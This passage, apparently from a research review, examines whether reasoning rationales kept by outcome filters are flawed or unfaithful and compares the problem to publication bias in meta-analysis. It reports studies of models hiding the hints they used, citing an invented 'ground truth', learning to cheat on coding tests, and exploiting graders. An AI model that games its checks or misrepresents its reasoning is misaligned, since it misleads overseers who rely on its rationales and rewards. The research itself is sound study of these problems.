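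Hints can also leave visible traces in the text. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model 18,388 case histories with the correct diagnoses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on the teacher's rationales. The teacher often wrote phrases such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The student learned to cite a "ground truth" too, and did so in 33.9% of its rationales on 2,000 test cases where it wasn't given the diagnosis. Of those citations, 89.1% named the wrong disease.

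Singh and colleagues then trained a second student on the same rationales with every such phrase deleted. It produced the phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases and was slightly more accurate (19.6% compared with 17.2%). It also corrected itself much less often, 0.15 times per response instead of 0.83. They trained each student only once, so part of the accuracy difference may be due to chance.

The first student's accuracy was 2.7% where it cited a wrong "ground truth", compared with 20.5% where it cited none. The wrong-citation cases were also harder for the other models, which accounts for some of the drop. But the second student still got 10.6% of them right, so the invented citations probably also lowered the first student's accuracy.

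The filter in this experiment deleted phrases from the rationales but kept the rest. In the example Singh and colleagues print, it removes only one sentence. The teacher wrote the remaining text knowing the diagnosis, so the filter removed the clearest sign of the problem but did not make the reasoning independent of the answer.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Models also use hints without mentioning them. In the usual experiment, researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", and select the cases where the model switches to B. They then check whether the rationale mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints only 39% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) documents after-the-fact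 justifications in more natural conditions.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how it is checked. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify 10,276 cases in which twelve open models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three models to review the cases without a match raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the rationale treated the hint as a reason for the answer in 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1 the three figures were 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%, all far above the 39% reported by Chen and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different version of the model. When the hint was a person's opinion, the panel method found acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. The two methods can disagree because a model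 can mention the person in passing and still present the answer as its own work.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that omits a hint can be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. When they tested three small Llama and Gemma models, checking only whether the rationales mentioned the hint marked at least 80% of them as unfaithful. They then made the models unlearn individual steps from those rationales. For one Llama model, at least half of the rationales they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This test is lenient because a rationale needs only one such step to pass.

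Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeatedly to see whether a model would ever mention the hint. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one rationale mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks. One honest rationale among 16 shows that the model can mention the hint, but it is little evidence about the other 15, any of which may end up in a training set. In the 2026 version of their paper, they do not claim that all rationales are faithful, only that the absence of hint words does not prove a rationale unfaithful.

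METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It describes the rationale as a scratchpad that models use for tasks requiring memory or planning, and says most safety analyses don't need the rationale to be completely faithful.

Most hint studies are more fundamentally limited as evidence about training data, because their hints usually point to wrong answers and an outcome filter would discard the rationales they count. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, came closer to STaR's situation. They took math problems that a model had got wrong, suggested the correct answer, and kept the rationales that reached it without mentioning the suggestion. This produced 185 rationales from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B, all of which would pass an outcome filter.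 In one, a model that had first chosen option E wrote a coherent derivation of option B after seeing the hint.

Even here, the hint may not have produced the answer. When Angdembay and colleagues had the models retry the same problems without a hint, the models solved 59% of them, so many of the hinted successes could have resulted from ordinary variation between attempts.

### Doubts about the metrics

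Measures such as CIR assume that a model which relies on its rationale will change its answer when part of the rationale is missing. Comparisons with human judgment cast doubt on this assumption. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains rationales that people labeled faithful or unfaithful. On its logic questions, a test that makes the model answer early, much as CIR does, agreed with the labels about as well as chance or worse, with Cohen's kappa between −0.15 and 0.13 for the four models tested.

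Angdembay and colleagues used the same labels to examine a related metric, the average change in the answer's probability when steps are deleted one at a time. A larger change is supposed to indicate a more faithful rationale. Among correct answers, however, a faithful rationale scored higher than an unfaithful one only a third of the time, which is worse than chance. The average change was 0.23 for faithful rationales and about 0.41 for those that people had labeled as written after the fact.

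They suggest that a model which can really solve a problem can still reach the answer when a step is missing, whereas a rationalization built to reach a given answer fails without that step. The metric also gave results in the wrong direction on their hinted math problems, though they had taken the unhinted rationales from problems the model could already solve, which favors this explanation. They report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also found worse-than-chance results when testing metrics of this kind on cases constructed so that the truth was known.

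This affects some of Yu and colleagues' conclusions more than others. A low CIR may only mean that the model can solve the problem without writing anything down, and the rationale could still describe a valid method that the model knows. The runs without reasoning support the narrower claim that the reasoning was unnecessary on those tasks, and that support does not depend on CIR measuring faithfulness well. A high CIR does not show that the reasoning is faithful, because a rationalization built around a known answer could also score well.

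Reading the rationale worked better in Angdembay and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4o-mini saw the question and the rationale but not the correct answer. Given pairs of rationales that had both reached the correct answer, it ranked them in the right order 83% of the time. But people had assigned the labels by reading the same texts, so this shows that a model can reproduce human judgments, which may miss a well-hidden rationalization. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which rationales omit or misrepresent what caused the model's behavior. Human reviewers and leading models often did no better than chance on these tasks.

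### How many correct answers have unfaithful rationales?

Of these studies, only Yu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues trained models on their own attempts, and neither group counted how many of the rationales they kept were unfaithful. Singh and colleagues trained a student on another model's rationales. The hint studies and the tests of metrics used finished models. The best available estimates of how often a correct answer has an unfaithful rationale also come from finished models.

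In the *FaithCoT-Bench* data that Angdembay and colleagues analyzed, annotators labeled 14% of the rationales with correct answers (107 of 789) as unfaithful, compared with 45% of those with wrong answers. Keeping only the rationales with correct answers would have cut the unfaithful share from 26% to 14%. However, the annotators may have known which answers were correct and judged those rationales more leniently.

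In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for final answers that the preceding reasoning didn't support. They cut correct solutions to AIME problems at various points, had the model continue from each cut 128 times, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. In some solutions, this rate stayed near zero until it jumped suddenly near the end. This happened in 20% of correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% by Qwen2.5-7B, 5% to 6% by two Llama 3.1 models, and none by Qwen3-32B. The researchers excluded problems that a model always solved, so the shares across all correct answers would be lower.

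Bachmann and colleagues attribute these late jumps almost entirely to lucky guesses, although a hard calculation in the last line could produce the same pattern. CIR would miss such guesses because it is highest when the answer becomes likely only at the end. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B generates a long rationale that makes no progress, then gives the correct answer, 80, with a statement that the reasoning doesn't support it. The rationale is flawed because nothing in it leads to 80, but it is arguably still faithful, since the model did guess.

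## Does flawed reasoning in the training data harm the trained model?

Experiments on this question seem to contradict each other. Some models learned more from uncleaned data than from cleaned data, or improved after training on solutions with wrong answers. Others got worse after training on solutions with correct answers but bad steps. Hardly any of these experiments changed only the soundness of the reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the amount of data, its style and the kind of error.

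### When cleaning removes data

Ho and colleagues also tested whether it helps to remove the 47 flawed rationales from their Date Understanding data. They fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on three versions of the data and tested them on 111 other questions.

| Training set | Accuracy, 1.3 billion parameters | Accuracy, 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 rationales with correct answers | 38.7% | 60.4% |
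| The 123 without flaws | 28.8% | 55.0% |
| 123 drawn at random from the 170 | 18.9% | 50.5% |

The model trained on the cleaned set scored 10 and 5 points lower than the one trained on the full set. But the full set was the cleaned set plus the 47 flawed rationales, so it was also 38% larger. The random draw was the same size as the cleaned set, and about 34 of its 123 rationales would be flawed. The model trained on it scored 10 and 4.5 points lower than the one trained on the cleaned set. In this experiment, then, training on a flawed rationale helped less than training on a sound one but more than leaving it out. Even a flawed rationale shows what a worked answer looks like, and a larger set means more training updates when the number of passes is fixed.

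These results are noisy, since 5 points on this test is only about six questions. Ho and colleagues conclude that the quality of rationales trades off against their quantity. This trade-off matters less to a developer who can sample more attempts to replace the ones removed.

Dataset size also complicates the comparison in *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to reason more briefly. Training on 1,000 unfiltered rationales gave 50.0% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the 421 with correct answers. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and its rationales probably differed in length too. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gap is equivalent to two problems.

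In their main data set, Fan and colleagues kept the whole rationale when a second model couldn't solve the problem even with the rationale's help, then appended the correct answer. Some of those texts may combine faulty reasoning with a right answer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks still changed by only −2.9 to +0.4 points in the four models they trained. The same training also shortened the rationales by about a third, so the effect of any faulty ones can't be isolated.

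### Training on wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models on solutions that an outcome filter would throw away. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each problem and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on right-answer solutions, wrong-answer solutions or solutions written by people. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% after the right-answer ones and 40% after the wrong-answer ones.

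The human solutions were probably worse training data than the model-written ones because of their style. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 30% when trained on human solutions to MATH problems and 34% when trained on Gemma-2-27B's own solutions that reached the right answer. It scored 37% when trained on the human solutions after Gemma-2-27B had reworded them without changing their content. The better results from model-written solutions are therefore weak evidence that flawed reasoning is harmless.

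Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer solutions by the same writer is more useful. On GSM8K, models trained on either set scored nearly the same, though each set had only 594 solutions. On MATH and short programming problems, models trained on right-answer solutions usually scored 2 to 6 points higher. The gap was much larger on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 34% to 38% on it after training on right-answer solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer ones.

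The gaps elsewhere were probably small partly because the final answer was a poor guide to the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer solutions from Gemma, and found that four of the right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed and six of the wrong-answer ones had only minor problems. In Countdown, the answer is itself a calculation that a computer can check, so bad arithmetic rarely passes and the right-answer set should contain much less flawed reasoning.

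They also had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately bad solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with solutions that reached the right answer. The table shows the best accuracy Gemma-2-2B reached on 500 MATH problems.

| Share of deliberately bad solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

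Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerating 25% flawed solutions, because its 18% accuracy was about the same as the 17% it reached with human solutions. But its accuracy was more than a fifth lower than with the set that had no planted errors. When trained only on flawed solutions, it did worse than before fine-tuning, when it solved 12% of problems without examples.

These planted solutions all had wrong answers, so an outcome filter would have removed them. Their errors may also be of a different kind from those in flawed rationales that pass the filter. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examines 601 rationales with wrong answers and reports in its error analysis that early errors typically carried through to the end. In a rationale that passes the filter, the error must have cancelled out, dropped out of the argument or happened not to change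 the answer.

### Bad steps in solutions with correct answers

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues tested rationales that pass the answer check. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled solutions from the tuned model, kept up to four correct ones per problem, and trained the original model on those. Although only their answers had been checked, these solutions worked as well as twice as much data from GPT-4 and Gemini.

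When Setlur and colleagues kept the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems and added more correct solutions to them, up to 128,000, accuracy leveled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps that the answer check missed, but repeating the same problems so often could have a similar effect.

To test their explanation, they looked for steps from which the model usually went on to a wrong answer, and inserted such steps into its correct solutions. The model trained on the altered solutions was less accurate than the model that had written the originals. Because the final answers were still correct, this is more direct evidence of harm than the experiments with wrong-answer solutions. However, the planted steps were more common than naturally occurring ones, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from an ordinary kept set.

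The proposed mechanism is that fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each step from everything before it. If a valid step follows a wrong one, the model learns to expect the valid step after the wrong one. That connection may hold for the training problem but fail on other problems.

Setlur and colleagues reduced the damage by scoring individual steps. They had the model continue several times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer, then trained it to avoid steps that made a right answer less likely. This raised accuracy by more than 6 points in a model that had learned the bad steps. But the score depends on final answers, so a fallacy that reliably leads to the right answer would score well.

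### Does reinforcement learning favor sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers alone still improves the reasoning. They introduce a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which is stricter than pass@K because at least one of the K attempts must have accurate and complete reasoning as well as the right answer. If d of n sampled attempts meet both conditions,

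CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts reach the right answer, but only 2 of them with sound reasoning. Pass@10 is then 67%, while CoT-Pass@10 is 19%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by RLVR. Under pass@K, the original model caught up as K grew, a result that other researchers had taken as a sign that RLVR adds no new ability. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics problems.

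Wen and colleagues also explain why this could happen. If sound attempts succeed more often than flawed ones, DeepSeek-AI's algorithm gives sound attempts a positive advantage on average and flawed attempts a negative one. In the earlier example, 30% of attempts were sound and a quarter of flawed attempts succeeded, so the pass rate was 0.475. The average advantage is then about +1.05 for sound attempts and −0.45 for flawed ones.

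That average can hide a flawed method that works unusually well. With a pass rate of P, any method that succeeds with probability h has an average advantage of

(h − P) / √(P(1 − P))

Training therefore reinforces every method that succeeds more often than the model's current average. A faulty shortcut that works 90% of the time would get an advantage of +0.85 in the example, nearly as much as sound reasoning. As the pass rate rises, weaker shortcuts fall below the average and training starts to suppress them. But once every attempt at a question succeeds, all advantages are zero, so training on that question doesn't replace the flawed reasoning that remains.

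The training run that Wen and colleagues examined fits this account. The contamination rate fell steadily from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR can reinforce faulty reasoning if a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

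An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in all these results. Wen and colleagues had the model read each rationale several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems themselves, but it may still have favored the trained model's style. The experiment also had no comparison run that rewarded only sound rationales, so its results don't show how much the flawed ones slowed the improvement.

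### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of what happens when the automatic check in RLVR makes mistakes. They conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but if a model can learn to trigger a mistake, its real performance may stop improving or collapse while its reward keeps rising.

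For random mistakes, the strength of the training signal depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of bad attempts that the check accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good attempts that it rejects. A perfect check has a J of 1. In theory, learning slows as J falls toward 0, stops at 0, and goes in the wrong direction below 0.

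Accepting a flawed rationale with the right answer is no mistake if the goal is only a correct answer, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning. The false-positive rate is then g, the success rate of flawed attempts, and J is the success rate of sound attempts minus g. Wen and colleagues assume that this difference is positive. If sound attempts always succeed, J is 0.99 when g is 1% and 0.5 when g is 50%. J can be negative on a question with a bad reference answer, such as the one about Billy and the train station, where sound reasoning fails and only a flawed rationale passes.

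Two results from the review show how different the outcomes can be:

- *Random errors.* Researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.
- *An error the model can trigger.* In a set of arithmetic tasks, the check accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

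The first result offers limited reassurance, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. Training on completely random rewards also raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points, possibly because its earlier training data included the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

Some flawed rationales resemble random errors. A wild guess among five options sometimes reaches the correct answer, as does a chance cancellation like the one in the reflection problem, but the model can't reliably repeat either. Other flawed rationales come from habits that it can repeat, such as assuming that a triangle is equilateral, trusting a pattern after three cases, or writing steps around a remembered answer. Such habits account for more than half of the flawed solutions that Mang and colleagues sorted.

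The review includes natural examples of both kinds. In one study, weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the wrong programs didn't become more common during training and accuracy on new problems didn't suffer. In another, models had to find the rule behind a set of labeled examples but were graded only on the labels they predicted. Some learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one model did this in up to 74% of the hard tasks.

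A small amount of bad data can also prepare a model to learn a shortcut later. In another study, researchers fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating on a coding task. During subsequent reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without that fine-tuning also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stalled. When the researchers kept only examples with real solutions, the inherited cheating disappeared.

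The "python" experiment overstates how much outcome filtering would hurt accuracy. The experiment's check accepted wrong answers, so the model stopped producing right ones. An outcome filter with good reference answers keeps only right answers, and a shortcut that works on the training questions will usually work on similar test questions. Accuracy may therefore stay high despite flawed reasoning, until the model is given a problem on which the shortcut fails.

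### Harm to honesty and oversight

Developers read rationales to find out what a model is doing, and training can make the rationales less useful for this without lowering accuracy. For instance, Singh and colleagues' student model learned to cite a "ground truth" that it had never seen.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether bad reasoning can spread bad behavior even when every final answer in the training data is good. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. A dishonest program could pass the wrong test by treating that case specially. The experiment had three steps:

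1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if it must special-case its solution. It did so 28% of the time.
2. Take ten attempts per problem, keep only honest programs, and check them again with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on those examples, with the instruction to pass the tests deleted.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the researchers left the instruction in the training data. The reasoning before the honest programs likely caused the increase. Half of the rationales mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model had to write a function that finds the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround, and then wrote the correct function.

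STaR's rationalization step similarly generates text with a special prompt and then deletes the prompt. But the evidence from this experiment is limited. Azarbal and colleagues used one set of coding problems and a multiple-choice variant of it, and didn't train a model on the programs alone to confirm that the reasoning was responsible. Training on the same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Still, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in every model. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

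Rewarding only the outcome can also fail to improve poor explanations. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a setting in which a program can score a model's explanation of a decision exactly. Training on that score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87 on new cases. Training on the outcome alone left it at 0.71, largely because 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. A looser check, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, led the model to pad its explanations; one cited eight features when only three mattered.

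Developers can't rely on the training record to reveal such problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rewards can rise while a growing share of responses exploit the check. It also shows that even a record of every prompt, response and reward, along with the model's probabilities and gradients, can't identify those responses on its own, because different assignments of which responses are truly correct can fit the same record. A publication-bias test on a kept set would have even less information, since it would lack the failed attempts. To detect flawed rationales, it would need an assumption about how they differ from sound ones.

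## What would a publication-bias method have to estimate here?

To be useful here, a publication-bias method would have to estimate what share of the kept rationales are flawed, which the developer running the outcome filter doesn't know. A meta-analyst tries to work out from the published studies how journals chose them and what the missing ones found. The developer already has both kinds of information, because they wrote the selection rule and can read the discarded rationales.

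### How the terms match

| Meta-analysis | Filtered reasoning data | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Study | One attempt at a question | A developer can easily generate more attempts |
| Result, usually an estimate with a standard error | Final answer, right or wrong | A right answer has no size or precision |
| Significance threshold | Match with the reference answer | The reference answer can be wrong |
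| Journals' preference for significant results | Outcome filter | The developer wrote the rule |
| File drawer | Discarded set | The developer can read it |
| True effect | Soundness of the reasoning | Soundness varies between attempts at one question, and a reader can check it |
| 5% chance that a useless drug passes | g, the chance that a flawed attempt passes | Nobody sets g |

The match is weakest for the true effect. Ten trials of a drug are all evidence about the same effect, so pooling them gives a better estimate. Ten attempts at one question, however, may include six sound rationales and four flawed ones, and the results of nine are little help in judging the tenth. But a rationale does contain the steps whose soundness is in doubt, so a reader can examine them directly. No trial report contains the true effect, which is partly why meta-analysts rely on indirect tests.

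### What selection models estimate

Selection models deal most directly with the filter, because they describe how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) introduced one in which this chance changes in steps as the p-value crosses certain levels. Suppose journals print every significant result and one in ten of the others. If readers see 100 significant results and 10 others, each of the others stands for ten studies, so researchers must have produced about 100 results of each kind. In practice, analysts don't know the one-in-ten weight beforehand, so Hedges's model estimates the weights together with the mean and variance of the true effects.

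Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give a general formula for the distribution of published results:

published density of x = f(x | θ) × p(x) / E[p(X) | θ]

Here θ is a study's true effect, f(x | θ) is the distribution of results such a study could produce, and p(x) is the chance that journals publish result x. The denominator is the average chance of publication for studies with that effect.

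They prove that data can reveal p(x) in two ways, one of which uses replications. If journals ignored results when deciding what to publish, an original study and its replication would be interchangeable, so a large effect followed by a small one would be as common as the reverse. The excess of the first pattern shows how much journals favor large effects. In experimental economics and psychology, this method suggests that journals are over 30 times more likely to publish significant results than insignificant ones.

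The other way compares precise studies with imprecise ones. If there is no selection and precision is unrelated to the true effect, the imprecise estimates should be distributed like the precise ones, with more noise. Using this method, Andrews and Kasy estimate that studies finding a significant negative effect of minimum wages on employment are about three times more likely to appear than studies with insignificant results.

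Both approaches recover p(x) only up to a constant factor, because if journals published half as many papers of every kind, the mix of published papers would stay the same.

An outcome filter makes this problem trivial. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so p(1) = 1 and p(0) = 0. A developer could apply the replication method by running the model once more on each kept question. Some pairs would have a right answer followed by a wrong one, but none would have the reverse, because every kept answer is right. The method would correctly estimate that p(0) = 0, which the developer already knew from the filter's code.

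Knowing the weights doesn't help estimate the contamination rate either. In the formula, let θ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. A kept answer always has x = 1, so the numerator is the chance of a right answer. The denominator is the same, because the filter keeps all the right answers and no others. They cancel, leaving a probability of 1 for every value of θ. Right answers all have the same value, unlike significant results, which differ in size and so would still contain some evidence about true effects even if nothing else were published. For example, an estimate five standard errors from zero suggests a larger effect than an equally precise one that barely reaches significance.

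In *Sampling models for selective inference*, García Rasines and Young (2025) discuss inference when the selection rule is known. They base it on the information the data contain beyond the fact of selection. They warn that when the rule is completely unknown, the model becomes "highly non-identifiable", meaning that very different explanations fit the data equally well. A developer knows the rule, but a record of right answers contains no information beyond the fact that they passed.

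### Why answers alone can't settle the contamination rate

Adding the discarded attempts helps less than one might expect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) treats a model's attempts at one problem as independent draws with the same chance of success. Under that assumption, the number of right answers depends only on the pass rate, and many combinations of s (the share of sound attempts) and g give the same pass rate. The table shows four ways to get 475 right answers from 1,000 attempts.

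| s | g | Right answers | Wrong answers | Flawed rationales among right answers | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0 | 475 | 525 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.45 | about 0.045 | 475 | 525 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 475 | 525 | 175 | 37% |
| 0 | 0.475 | 475 | 525 | 475 | 100% |

A million attempts would measure the pass rate very precisely, but all four explanations would still fit it. If the pass rate is P, the contamination rate is 1 − s/P, and s can be anything from 0 to P. No statistical method can determine s from the record of right and wrong answers alone, because that record is equally likely under every possible value of s. To estimate contamination, the developer needs information about s or g from outside the record.

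The pass rate on a question can't be lower than g, so a pass rate of 1% shows that g is at most 1% for that question. This limit would apply to every question if g were the same for all of them, but g varies widely. A low pass rate also doesn't mean the data is clean, since all the correct answers could be lucky guesses. The pattern of wrong answers could help estimate g, but only with an assumption about how often flawed attempts reach the right answer compared with each wrong one.

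A test could instead use some feature of the text, such as its length or how confident the model was in its words. But such a feature may only reflect how hard the problem is, as Bulut's results show. Researchers have built predictors that use signals from early in a rationale to forecast whether the answer will be right. They often evaluate these predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with 0.5 being chance. On 192,000 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the rationale reached 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published predictor that uses only the first four tokens. It reached 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, so its predictions reflected problem difficulty.

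Although these predictors forecast right answers rather than sound reasoning, a test for flawed rationales has the same problem. Harder questions tend to have higher contamination rates, so a feature that only reflects difficulty would correlate with contamination across a data set but could still be useless for telling which of two solutions to the same question is flawed.

### Developers and outsiders

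Someone who downloads a released data set is more like a meta-analyst. Andrews and Kasy distinguish readers who see only published results from those who also know how many studies went unpublished, for example because researchers registered them in advance. A reader may also be able to see the unpublished results. With an outcome filter, anyone who knows the number of discarded attempts knows all their results, because every discarded attempt was wrong. Examining the reasoning in those attempts requires the discarded texts.

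Many public data sets contain only successes. For example, *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes removing the examples that failed verification. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did the same for the math and code in their first large release, but their second release combined about 600,000 verified examples with 200,000 unverified ones. They later tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none significantly improved the trained model, which weakens the case for discarding failures.

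Other releases let an outsider calculate what share of solutions is missing. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, report that they kept 2.7 million of 4.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 million of 1.0 million by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. That is 62% overall, but it isn't the pass rate on a typical problem because they sampled more solutions for harder problems.

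An outsider could also misunderstand the rule in Moshkov and colleagues' filter. They had no extracted answer for 90,000 of their 540,000 problems, and another 260,000 were proof problems they had converted into questions with answers. For all of these, about 65% of the total, they used the most common answer among the sampled solutions as the reference. The filter therefore gave that answer a weight of 1, whether or not it was right. They did remove multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which should make lucky guesses less common.

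An outsider can estimate more from Nemotron-Math. With eight attempts at each of 347,000 problems in each of six settings, Du and colleagues must have generated about 16.7 million solutions, of which 7.5 million, or 45%, remain. The share ranges from 28% for low-effort solutions without Python to 69% for high-effort solutions with it, both on problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum. An outsider can also estimate pass rates for individual problems. If three solutions to a problem remain in one setting, the other five presumably failed, assuming that Du and colleagues removed solutions only for wrong answers.

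In *DeepDistill*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) released far more. They had three models attempt each of 3.34 million questions four times, which makes about 40 million responses. Their data set contains roughly that many, so it must include most of the failures. They scored the responses automatically and calculated each model's pass rate on each question.

| Data set | Failed attempts | What an outsider can work out | Source |
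|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114K | Removed from math and code | The remaining math and code answers passed a check | Guha and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | Removed from about 600,000 examples, unfiltered in about 200,000 | The answers in the verified part passed a check | Guha and colleagues |
| OpenMathReasoning | Removed | 62% of all attempts passed | Moshkov and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Math | Removed | About 45% of all attempts passed, with estimates for each problem | Du and colleagues |
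| AM-DeepSeek-Distilled-40M | Included | Pass rates for each question and model | Tian and colleagues |

Some data sets are not selected on answers alone. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a method that gives a model hints as it reasons through problems, including proofs. The method produced accepted rationales for 2,130 of 2,500 problems, and the paper calls the result "selected on completion by construction". An outsider who knows this can at least tell that the model ignored or contradicted every hint on the 370 missing problems.

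Pass rates give an outsider more of the information the developer has, but by the argument above, neither can work out the contamination rate from them. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), which describes an earlier collection of 1.8 million solutions, includes an example with a right answer but flawed reasoning. The paper notes that simple filters would struggle to detect such cases, suggests having a model like GPT-4 grade the solutions, and leaves this to future work.

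### The nearest existing work

No study appears to have applied a publication-bias test to a model's own filtered training data. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) connects publication bias with AI training, but it covers the bias that models absorb from scientific papers. The closest work, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026), examines what happens when researchers measure the faithfulness of rationales only where the answer is right. The filter is the same, but it is used in evaluation rather than to select training data.

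Let C be 1 if an answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the attempt has some property of interest and 0 otherwise. The gap Δ is the share with that property among right answers minus the share among all attempts:

Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

This is pure algebra, so it holds exactly for any property, including soundness. In the example with s = 0.3 and g = 0.25, filtering raises the share of sound rationales by 33 points, from 30% to 63%. But calculating the covariance requires knowing which attempts were sound in both the kept and discarded sets, so using the formula still requires checking the reasoning.

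Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic tasks made of linked steps. They gave a model each task, then separately gave it a version with one intermediate value changed. They counted a correct answer to the changed task as a sign that the model's answer followed from the steps. The results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 1,000 tasks were:

| | Original task right | Original task wrong |
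|---|---|---|
| Changed task right | 299 | 208 |
| Changed task wrong | 216 | 277 |

The model passed the changed version 58.1% of the time on the 515 tasks it originally got right, compared with 50.7% across all tasks, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and only one of those gaps was statistically significant on its own.

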